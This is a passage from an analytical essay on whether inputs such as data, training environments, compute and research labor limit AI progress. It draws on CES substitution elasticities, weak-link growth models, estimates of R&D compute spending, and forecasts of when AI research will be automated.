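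Tadepalli derives the corresponding limit for AI research. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and L people work on the others, research capacity cannot exceed

L · (1/(1−α))^(1/(1−σ)),

even with unlimited compute for running AI researchers. At Tadepalli's baseline σ of 0.61, AI that can do 90% of the tasks could raise research capacity up to about 370-fold. People contribute a factor of 10 by concentrating on the remaining tenth of the tasks, and the abundance of AI labor on the other tasks contributes a factor of about 37.

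Actual research may be far from reaching this limit. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit about 11-fold, but research capacity rises that much only if there are enough AI researchers to take advantage of it.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to estimate these effects for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti call a task a weak link when its low output holds back everything else. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT list essential tasks in US industries and estimate the share that machines performed in each decade. They combined its answers with official data on output, capital and labor.

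Jones and Tonetti found that, in every sector, machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did. They estimate that if machines had improved just as fast but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth in private business through 2023 would not have happened. Better machines alone would soon have hit a ceiling, which the economy avoided because machines took over more tasks. The result relies heavily on ChatGPT's judgments. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's figure, the machines' measured lead in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

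With σ at 0.3, the ceiling formula implies that making software infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%, since software accounts for only about 2% of GDP. Making all cognitive work infinitely productive, with its share assumed to be a third of GDP, would raise GDP by just under 20%. That gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5, and at σ = 0.75 GDP would more than triple.

In their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti let machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

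| | AI continues the trend in private business | All machines improve as they did in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Initial economic growth | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Almost 10% in 2040 |
| If machines can eventually do every task | Growth explodes, but much later | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |

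Both versions assume that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls toward a low rate set by that 0.5%. In the private-business version, the limit makes no visible difference for 75 years because the economy is still far from it.

The slow version depends on the choice of σ. Growth in the model can explode without any population growth when a measure of increasing returns exceeds 1. Jones and Tonetti give this approximation for it:

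(human improvement + automation rate / (1−σ)) / economic growth.

For private business, this is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7)/3%, or about 1, and their more exact figure is 0.95. If σ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the approximation would give 1.3, so growth would eventually explode. Estimates of σ are not precise enough to rule out either value.

The results have also changed between drafts. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's post *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (February 2026) put the machines' lead at 5 points or more instead of 3. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026), Bayesian Investor discusses a scenario in which growth reaches 13% in 2040, but expects at least 30% by then because they think automation will happen sooner than in any of the paper's scenarios. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey attributes much of the wider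 disagreement to economists' belief that weak links are serious constraints.

Part of the dispute is therefore about how soon the weak links will disappear. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Jones and Tonetti's data ends in 2023 for private business and 2017 for computers, so it provides little evidence about how quickly current AI systems could take over the weak links.

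### From an economy's tasks to a developer's inputs

In any CES function with σ below 1, whether the inputs are tasks in an economy or inputs to training, a fixed input limits output, and the slowest-growing input sets the long-run growth rate. But the values of σ in the economic models, and the studies behind them, aren't evidence about compute and training data. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 for substitution between tasks such as tilling soil and planting seed, partly because studies find low substitution between capital and labor.

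An AI developer's scarce input is also likely to grow much faster than the 0.5% a year at which people improve in Jones and Tonetti's model. A developer can hire chemists away from other industries and increase its expert hours many times over in a few years, whereas an economy can't hire workers from outside itself, so its human labor grows slowly whatever people are willing to pay.

When models take over the writing and grading of training tasks in one field, developers can move its experts' hours to other fields. This raises the ceiling even if total hours stay the same, as automation does in Tadepalli's formula.

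### Extreme input ratios

A ceiling is a prediction about what happens when one input becomes far more abundant than another, and no developer has observed such conditions. Using the CES formula means assuming that σ stays the same under those conditions. If compute can replace data even at a very poor rate, the ceiling disappears.

Suppose σ is still 0.5 and a developer has one unit of data. The developer can use 1,000 units of compute to generate each additional unit of synthetic data, and the remaining compute goes to training. With 100 units of compute, the best division gives an output of 2.07, compared with 1.98 without synthetic data. Researchers would struggle to detect a difference that small. With a million units of compute, output would be about 1,900, compared with just under 2 without synthetic data.

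Tadepalli's model contains a similar change. As long as AI can do only a limited share of research tasks, compute and human labor are complements. Once that share is high enough, people and AI systems work on the same tasks, and research capacity becomes the sum of their labor, so human labor no longer limits it.

But substitution can also get harder at extreme ratios. In the S-curve model of RL, σ was close to 1 early in training and fell to 0.5 or below near the ceiling. So estimates of σ from ordinary input ratios could understate or overstate the eventual limit.

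### Redirecting effort toward the scarce input

Developers can try to change the growth rates in the earlier example. If data limits progress, they have good reason to work on data. The elasticity of substitution is therefore likely to be higher over several years than over a few months.

In Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor equals σ, the elasticity between tasks, when the set of automated tasks is fixed. It is higher when firms can also choose which tasks to automate. In the model, if businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, capital's share of income would have fallen to almost zero by 2023, compared with its actual share of 42%.

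A developer can do something similar by choosing what its researchers work on. Suppose compute still grows 4x a year and data 1.5x, and research adds a threefold efficiency gain each year. If the researchers divide this gain equally, each input becomes 1.73 times as productive every year. Effective compute then grows 6.9x a year and effective data 2.6x, so with σ at 0.5, output grows 2.6x a year in the long run. If they concentrate on data instead, making it 2.83 times as productive each year and compute only 1.06 times, both effective inputs grow 4.2x a year, and so does output.

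Cobb-Douglas would give the same 4.2x with either division. A developer can therefore face a σ of 0.5 in any given year and still grow over the long run as if σ were 1. This assumes, perhaps too optimistically, that learning more from data is as easy as learning more from compute.

AI may also be better at improving some parts of training than others. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

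1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

This has the same form as the CES function with σ = 0.5. If the processes cost the same at first and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency (A) can at most double. Growth therefore speeds up only temporarily, unless people or AI systems start improving the first process too.

More capable AI can also loosen a data limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that it brings in money for data and compute, and that the resulting economic growth generates more data. But hiring experts, building environments and changing research priorities takes time, so the lower short-run elasticity is more relevant if AI progress speeds up greatly within a few months.

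## How well can substitution between inputs be measured?

The ceiling on growth depends heavily on the exact value of σ. The obvious way to measure σ is to observe how a company's mix of inputs changes with prices, but this can give the wrong answer if technology changes at the same time.

### Two explanations for one spending record

Suppose an AI company spends as much on compute as on labor. Over the next two years, the price of compute halves each year relative to wages, and the company shifts its budget toward compute.

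| Year | Price of compute relative to wages | Compute spending per dollar spent on labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | $1.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | $2.00 |

Perhaps compute and labor are good substitutes, with a σ of 1.5. The company then buys so much more of the cheaper input that its spending on it rises. But perhaps they are poor substitutes, with a σ of 0.5, and better tools have made an hour of labor 16 times as productive relative to a unit of compute. Labor has then become plentiful in effect, and the company puts its money into compute because compute is scarce. Both explanations fit exactly. For a company that minimizes costs,

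compute spending / labor spending = k · (b · r/w)^(1−σ),

where r is the price of compute, w is the wage, b is the productivity of labor relative to compute, and k is a constant. An analyst who sees only spending and prices can pick almost any σ and find values of b that fit.

The explanations lead to opposite forecasts. If compute halves in price again and b stays the same, compute spending per dollar of labor rises to $2.83 when σ is 1.5 and falls to $1.41 when σ is 0.5. If the company instead gets unlimited labor but no more compute, its output can grow without limit when σ is 1.5 but by at most half when σ is 0.5.

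*Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change* (Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez, 1978) showed, as Oberfield and Raval summarize it, that data on output, inputs and marginal products over time are not enough to determine σ. An economist also needs price changes that are unrelated to whether new technology favors one input.

*Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its simulations show that economists can recover both σ and the bias of technology under some conditions, and that estimating the production function together with the buyer's choices works better than using a single equation. Such estimates are difficult to make for AI companies because outsiders have few years of data and no agreed measure of research output.

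### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ between compute and labor in AI research. They assembled 27 observations, one per company per year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, they used financial statements to calculate wages, dividing staff spending by headcount. For the rest, they used researchers' salaries from job postings, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary makes up 40% of total pay. For the price of compute, they took the rent for the chips each company was probably using and adjusted it for the number of operations those chips perform.

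The headcounts include product and operations staff, because the source does not separate them from researchers. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which they took from Epoch AI's database of models.

Their baseline equation is

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where K is research compute and H is the number of staff. Each company has its own constant, which allows for lasting differences in productivity. The estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 by a simulation method. On this evidence, research labor and compute are strong substitutes.

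But an experiment may have to grow with the frontier to remain informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · K/T,

where T is training compute and x allows for learning from smaller experiments. If researchers can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. An operation has become much cheaper, but the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages because training runs have grown so much. This version adds training compute to the equation and gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of fixed proportions.

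The disagreement illustrates the problem Diamond and colleagues identified. Counting experiments amounts to assuming that each operation of research compute becomes less productive as training runs grow. Under that assumption, the same hiring and price data give a σ near 0 instead of 2.58.

The table shows how both estimates change with the data and method. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Data or method | σ with compute as the input | σ with experiments as the input |
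|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The compute version is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the checks qualitatively similar. Recalculating compute prices puts σ slightly below 1, and using only recent years leaves σ too uncertain to tell whether it is above or below 1.

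The last row uses local wages to try to find price changes unrelated to research methods. Local wages affect what a company pays its researchers but probably not how well compute can replace them. But wages predict relative prices much less well once the equation includes training compute, so part of their apparent strength may come from a shared upward trend.

The experiments version has a deeper weakness, which is that the number of experiments never changes, because the data fix research compute at a third of training compute every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so explaining 98% of the variation is little reason to trust the estimate. The near-zero σ means only that, for a given amount of training compute, headcounts did not vary much with relative prices.

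Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The compute version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the estimate of σ.

Neither estimate applies to the inputs of a training run, such as compute and expert-written tasks. Estimating how well compute replaces those tasks with a similar regression would require data on each developer's spending on tasks and the prices it paid, which companies don't publish. The closest evidence comes from training experiments such as the Chinchilla runs and ScaleRL.

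### How companies divide their research compute

The one-third assumption comes from a press report that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* notes that it is not entirely clear what this split means. Spending on training can include many runs that never lead to a released model.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, separate spending on final runs, which produce the released models, from other R&D compute spending. They estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public in January 2026, their filings made similar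 estimates possible.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for the two Chinese companies come from their accounts, but Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations, typical chip rents and the share of chip capacity that training uses. MiniMax's figure is especially uncertain because about 40% of its estimated training compute went to one video model. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

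A company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have tested, so it should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle it.

By these figures, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final runs, while Whitfill and Wu assumed a third as much. The error would be harmless if it were the same every year, because it would change only the constant in their equation. But a ratio that drifted over the decade would bias the estimates, and one observation per company isn't enough to tell whether it did.

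Figures for Anthropic are more recent but less detailed. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. In the first half of 2026, its total compute bill was $8.9 billion, with less than a third going to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). These totals don't separate final runs from experiments. Anthropic also estimated that, in one week, AI-driven research used about 12% of its R&D compute and safety work about 6% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026).

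More research compute could also explain part of Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, about 80% of which METR attributed to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. Accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In Tadepalli's example, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 · compute^0.45, so doubling both doubles progress, with labor contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute 1.37. Tadepalli says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. But if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI made its researchers more productive, AI is still an indirect cause of that part of the acceleration.

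### Does history rule out a low σ?

Before Whitfill and Wu's work, forecasters had to borrow a value of σ from other fields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI, which knew of no good estimate for AI research. Epoch AI pointed instead to Oberfield and Raval's figure of 0.7 for labor and capital in US manufacturing, and thought a σ that low would make a software-driven takeoff fizzle out. If compute and labor start with equal shares, a σ of 0.7 limits the gain in research effort from unlimited labor to about fivefold.

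Critics object that a CES function with such a low σ does not fit the history of AI. They roughly estimate that compute for experiments grew about a hundred-millionfold in the 13 years after 2012, while research labor grew perhaps a few thousandfold. If compute and labor had equal shares of spending in 2012, a σ of 0.7 implies that compute's share should since have fallen to about 1%, yet AI companies spend billions on it. If the shares are equal now, labor's share in 2012 should have been about 1%, and hiring more researchers then would have achieved almost nothing, which is also hard to believe.

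Companies buy more of an input that gets cheaper whenever σ is above zero, so the growth in quantities is not by itself evidence against a low σ. The objection depends on spending, which should have moved away from compute if σ is below 1. Better tools could have offset this shift by making researchers more productive, but at a σ of 0.7, keeping the spending shares equal would require labor's relative productivity to have grown by the same factor as the ratio of compute to labor, or roughly 30,000-fold.

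A better reply is to count near-frontier experiments instead of compute. Training runs have grown about as fast as total research compute, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have hardly changed, or even fallen. Effective research labor may have grown only about tenfold, allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With σ at 0.7, a tenfold rise in labor relative to experiments lowers labor's share from 50% to 27%. Compute would then limit progress more than before, but researchers would still be useful. This also explains why companies keep spending more on compute, since they need more of it just to run the same number of experiments.

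A thought experiment challenges this reply, however. If a company had as much compute as OpenAI, but its researchers were less able and thought ten times more slowly, a low σ between experiments and labor would imply that additional compute could be almost worthless to it. In reality, the company could probably still use the compute to search automatically through many designs or to run every experiment at a larger scale. A different production function could let compute always help while limiting what labor can add, but it would not be CES, which treats a shortage of either input the same way.

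The historical record seems to be strong evidence against a constant σ as low as 0.7 between labor and raw compute. It is much weaker evidence about σ between labor and experiments, because their ratio has changed far less. How an input is counted also matters for training tasks. Models master old tasks, so a developer's total number of tasks can grow quickly while the number that are still useful hardly grows.

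### What would identify σ

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that new evidence is needed because the existing data and assumptions are shakier than most people realize. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ. For example, a company could randomly assign some research teams more compute, others more help from AI agents, and others both. Year-to-year changes in technology could then not explain differences in the teams' progress.

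The size of the change would matter a lot. The table uses the CES function with equal weights, starting from one unit of each input and an output of 1.

| σ | Output after doubling one input | Output after a tenfold increase in one input | Increase in one input that makes up for halving the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | No amount is enough |
| 0.76 | 1.39 | 2.6 | 2.4-fold |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 2-fold |
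| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 1.7-fold |

Doubling one input mainly measures its output elasticity. To learn the elasticity of substitution (σ) from it, researchers would have to tell a 33% gain in output from a 46% gain, which would be difficult with a few teams working on different problems. A tenfold increase in the input makes different values of σ much easier to tell apart.

The same arithmetic applies to surveys of managers. Asking how much faster a team would progress with twice the compute would reveal little about σ, because the answers implied by different values of σ would differ by less than most managers' margin of error. A better question is how much more compute they would need to keep the same pace if they lost half their staff, which also avoids the need for a unit of research progress. But managers may never have faced such a trade-off, and might exaggerate if they thought their answers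 would affect their budgets.

A company could also vary the internal price of compute by letting each team trade part of its compute budget for staff or AI agents at a randomly set rate. Because the differences in rates would be unrelated to technical change, the company could estimate σ from the teams' choices, using an equation like Whitfill and Wu's. The estimate would apply to what teams can do within a few months, and it could miss benefits that spread to other teams.

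A developer can measure substitution between training inputs with a controlled grid, using the same methods to train a model at every combination of input amounts. Hoffmann and colleagues did this for model size and data, and Shen and colleagues did it for pretraining and RL compute. A developer could also vary RL compute, the number of environments and the expert hours spent on each task, then compare the combinations that reach the same score. Technology stays fixed within the grid, which removes the identification problem. The most informative runs would combine a great deal of compute with very few tasks, but a company has little commercial reason to pay for them. The tests would also have to include unfamiliar work.

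Published spending would reveal cost shares, but estimating σ would also require prices and some independent reason for them to change. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track three things, including how labs allocate compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their compute by type of workload and publish the split, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown. They think companies could cheat a basic version, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Such a log would help separate the compute used for experiments from the compute used for training, but it would leave out payments to experts and data vendors.

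Companies also have reasons to keep such information secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Detailed spending on environments and experts could be just as sensitive, because rivals could learn which inputs a leading developer considers worth buying.

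## How do separate inputs change when tasks are automated?

Nobody has measured σ for training inputs, but a forecaster can still work out how much the date of automation depends on σ. One way is to keep the automation schedule but replace effective compute with an index that combines several inputs. Another is to set a minimum of every input for each task, so AI can do the task only once developers have met all of its minimums.

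### A schedule that runs on a combined index

Davidson's best guess is that effective compute must rise 10,000-fold for AI to go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing 100%. Suppose the index must rise by the same factor. If the index is effective compute alone and grows 10x a year, this takes four years.

Now add a stock of useful environments that grows 3x a year and has equal weight. Both inputs start at 1. Under Cobb-Douglas the index grows by √(10 · 3), or about 5.5x a year, and the time needed is

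ln 10,000 / ln 5.48 = 5.4 years.

With σ at 0.5, the index reaches 10,000 when

2 / (1/10^t + 1/3^t) = 10,000.

By then the compute term is negligible, so environments have to reach about 5,000, which takes 7.8 years. The table gives the dates for other values of σ under the straight-line schedule.

| Elasticity of substitution | Years to 60% of tasks | Years to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute alone | 2.0 | 4.0 |
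| Infinite | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 0.76 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 4.2 | 8.4 |

σ is hard to estimate from early progress. After one year, AI can do 35% of tasks if σ is 1 and 33% if σ is 0.5. No survey of automation is precise enough to detect that difference, but the completion dates differ by more than two years.

Closing a 10,000-fold gap in the combined index means having 10,000 times as much of both inputs. But a gap estimated from past trends in effective compute already includes any lag in environments. If environments grew threefold whenever effective compute grew tenfold, automation still takes four years as long as that pattern holds. Environments delay automation only if they grow more slowly relative to compute than they did in the past.

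### What the starting stock changes

Environments might also be abundant or scarce at the start. In each row below, the index has to rise 10,000-fold from its starting level, and effective compute grows 10x a year.

| Environments at the start, relative to compute | Growth of environments | Years to 100%, σ = 0.5 | Years to 100%, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3x a year | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 times as abundant | 3x a year | 4.5 | 5.4 |
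| 1,000 times as abundant | 3x a year | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Equal | 30x a year | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| A hundredth as abundant | 30x a year | 2.8 | 3.2 |

With σ at 0.5 and a large enough surplus, the delay disappears because compute remains the scarce input almost to the end. Under Cobb-Douglas, a surplus doesn't shorten the delay, since only growth rates matter. A lower σ can therefore bring the date forward.

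If environments grow faster than compute, automation arrives sooner than forecast from effective compute alone. But if the two inputs start equal and σ is 0.5, even unlimited environments could only double the index, which would bring automation forward by 0.3 years, whereas slow growth in environments delays it by almost four. The gain is larger in the last row because compute that had been adding little becomes useful as environments catch up.

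Companies seem to want more good environments than they can buy, so the rows with a large surplus look unlikely. To choose among the other rows, we would need to know how many useful environments developers have and how fast that number is growing.

### The same change in a published model

The schedule does not have to be a straight line. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa uses an S-curve for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

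share = 1 / (1 + (E_half/E)^v).

E is effective compute, E_half is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation increases as effective compute grows. Kwa's range for 1/v is 1.5 to 4.2. When 1/v is 2.5, AI needs about 240 times as much effective compute to go from 50% to 90% of tasks, and another 400 times as much to go from 90% to 99%.

Kwa's starting growth rates are 2.6x a year for compute and 5x for software efficiency, or 13x for effective compute. If that rate held, going from 50% to 99% automation would take 4.5 years. Adding environments as an equally weighted input that grows 3x a year raises this to 6.3 years at σ = 1 and 9.8 years at σ = 0.5. These constant-growth figures are not Kwa's forecasts. In Kwa's model, compute growth slows after 2029, research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks, and the median date for 99% automation is in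 2032.

Kwa considers the link between effective compute and the automation of real tasks one of the two key uncertainties in such forecasts. Kwa also thinks continued progress may depend on finding new things to scale. Companies have already scaled up pretraining, RL from human feedback, RL for agents and the compute used to run models. Kwa expects scaling one or two more things could keep progress going.

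### A separate minimum for each task

A combined index counts a coding environment and a legal one as the same thing. That is hard to defend when training in one environment often carries over poorly to others, as Xi and colleagues found. If each task instead has its own requirements, the date at which AI can do it is

date = the largest value of ln(R) / ln(G) among its inputs,

where R is the factor by which an input still has to rise and G is its yearly growth factor.

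Tasks differ in how much it costs to check the result. A program can check a bug fix by running tests, while checking a contract requires an expert's rubric, and experts may disagree for years about whether a research direction was the right choice. Suppose each of these three tasks needs a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute and a 100-fold rise in training material specific to that task. A given budget buys more material when checking is cheaper, so the material might grow 10x a year for bug fixes, 3x for contracts and 1.5x for research directions.

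| Task | Year when compute is sufficient | Year when material is sufficient | Year of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Drafting a contract | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Choosing a research direction | 3.0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

A forecaster who looked only at effective compute would predict that AI could do all three tasks in year 3. If compute grew 100x a year, AI could fix bugs in year 2, but the other two dates wouldn't change. If models learned to grade contracts well enough for that material to grow 10x a year, contract drafting would move up to year 3 without any extra compute. Automation is uneven because extra compute helps only with tasks for which developers have already met the other requirements.

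Although no input can replace another in any single task, inputs can look more substitutable across the whole economy. With thousands of tasks, extra compute automates some and extra material automates others, so different mixes of inputs can automate the same total share of tasks. An analyst who saw only that share might estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ) well above zero.

The long delays depend on the extreme assumption that minimums are strict. More capable models may need less material for each new skill, and Shen and colleagues found that longer pretraining led to faster improvement during RL. If every tenfold rise in effective compute halves the material a task needs, AI can draft contracts in year 3 and choose research directions in year 4.2 instead of 11.4.

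### The record to late 2026

Progress so far broadly fits these predictions. RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. RL has been harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

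Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote the METR update behind that report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for which they added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

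These two failures suggest that developers still need people to supply training material for judgment-heavy work, since designing an evaluation is much like designing a training environment. But two tasks are a small sample, and METR's researchers have high standards for evaluations.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar division of labor. The company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

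The estimated doubling of the pace at Anthropic may not apply to more complex work, because much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks.

### Other explanations for uneven progress

Uneven progress alone doesn't show that tasks have separate input requirements. The original schedule also implies it, because tasks need different amounts of effective compute, and judgment-heavy tasks may simply be harder. The two accounts differ on whether adding material for a lagging field would help without more pretraining. Mercor's experiment, in which specialist tasks improved a Qwen model, favors separate requirements, but it doesn't show whether a larger model would have made the same gain without those tasks.

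Being easy to check isn't enough to make a task easy to automate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. Engineers can usually test inference code automatically by comparing its outputs and measuring its speed, so checking is probably not the main obstacle. Agents may lack suitable training tasks, since the most advanced inference code is private, or the work may need a more capable model.

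By August 2025, coding had also advanced more slowly than might have been expected from how easily code can be checked. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year on easily verified programming tasks. Greatly scaled-up RL might have brought time horizons of eight hours by August. Horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, but there were no very large jumps.

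*METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimates that time horizons are growing about 10x a year, compared with about 3x before 2024. It attributes much of this speed to the growth of RL compute from a small base, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizable share of compute spending. On this view, the boom in coding is partly temporary. There was little sign of a slowdown by November 2026, but growing help from AI in research could be hiding weaker returns from RL.

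Public code and mathematics also gave pretrained models a good start in coding, and companies have strong commercial reasons to improve coding first. The AI Futures Project notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reached annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion about nine months after its release. Other fields could catch up quickly when budgets shift if they lag mainly because companies have spent less on them, but the same money will buy less progress if they lag because checking is expensive.

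Some of the apparent unevenness may come from measurement. Benchmarks are easy to build when a program can score the answers, so researchers notice progress on those tasks first. Easy checking probably explains part of the lead in coding and mathematics, but public data also helps both fields, and commercial demand helps coding. The evidence so far is not enough to separate these effects.

### How forecasters adjust for data

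Forecasters mostly handle these problems by adjusting the model's output by hand. In December 2025 the AI Futures Model, with Eli Lifland's parameters, gave a median of late 2030 for full coding automation. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland explains that he moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown mistakes in the model and data bottlenecks that it leaves out. He guessed that modeling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", especially where developers can't fully rely on synthetic data, though he thought data could be less limiting than the model assumes. His 10th and 90th percentiles were mid-2027 and 2085.

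Lifland's adjustment lengthens a wait of about five years to six and a half. If data were the only reason for the delay and effective compute grew 10x a year, data with equal weight in the combined index would have to grow about 3.5x a year at σ = 1, or 5.3x at σ = 0.5. Lifland was also allowing for modeling mistakes, so he presumably had an even milder data shortage in mind.

Daniel Kokotajlo was less worried about limits in general, since the field had overcome so many. But he found two plausible: data efficiency (how much a model learns from a given amount of data) and the ability to keep learning after training. He thought AI might reach human level in both within a few years.

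By April 2026 Lifland had moved his median to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gives his previous median as early 2032, slightly sooner than the date in the December post. He moved it because coding agents had improved faster than expected, and he cut his estimate of the current doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4.5. The update cited no new evidence about data. In August he still listed data bottlenecks among his reasons for expecting automation later than the model predicted.

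By November he shared the forecast of Lifland and colleagues that a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. In their model, full coding automation comes first, so it should also arrive by then.

Fast progress in AI research is some evidence that data will not limit coding much. As Tadepalli points out, it is weaker evidence about other fields.

### What if compute growth slows?

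Data isn't the only input that could fall behind. Whitfill and colleagues studied what happens to time horizons if compute grows more slowly. In their model, which ties algorithmic progress to experiment compute, the long-run rule is

growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of experiment compute,

where λ is the strength of the response to experiment compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If experiment and training compute grow at the same rate, then

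growth of time horizon = 0.45 · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute.

Slower compute growth therefore does damage twice, once through smaller training runs and once through slower algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues combined this rule with OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown.

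Changing two of the model's assumptions changed its estimates. When human researchers were added, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. When the returns to training compute were allowed to diminish, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

Returns to compute can appear to diminish when another input doesn't grow with it. Among the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models that Whitfill and colleagues compared, time horizons leveled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the larger ones had more compute but no more data. Adjusting for this with the Chinchilla formula raised the share of variation explained by a single slope from 91% to 95%, so some of the apparent weakness in returns to compute came from a shortage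 of data.

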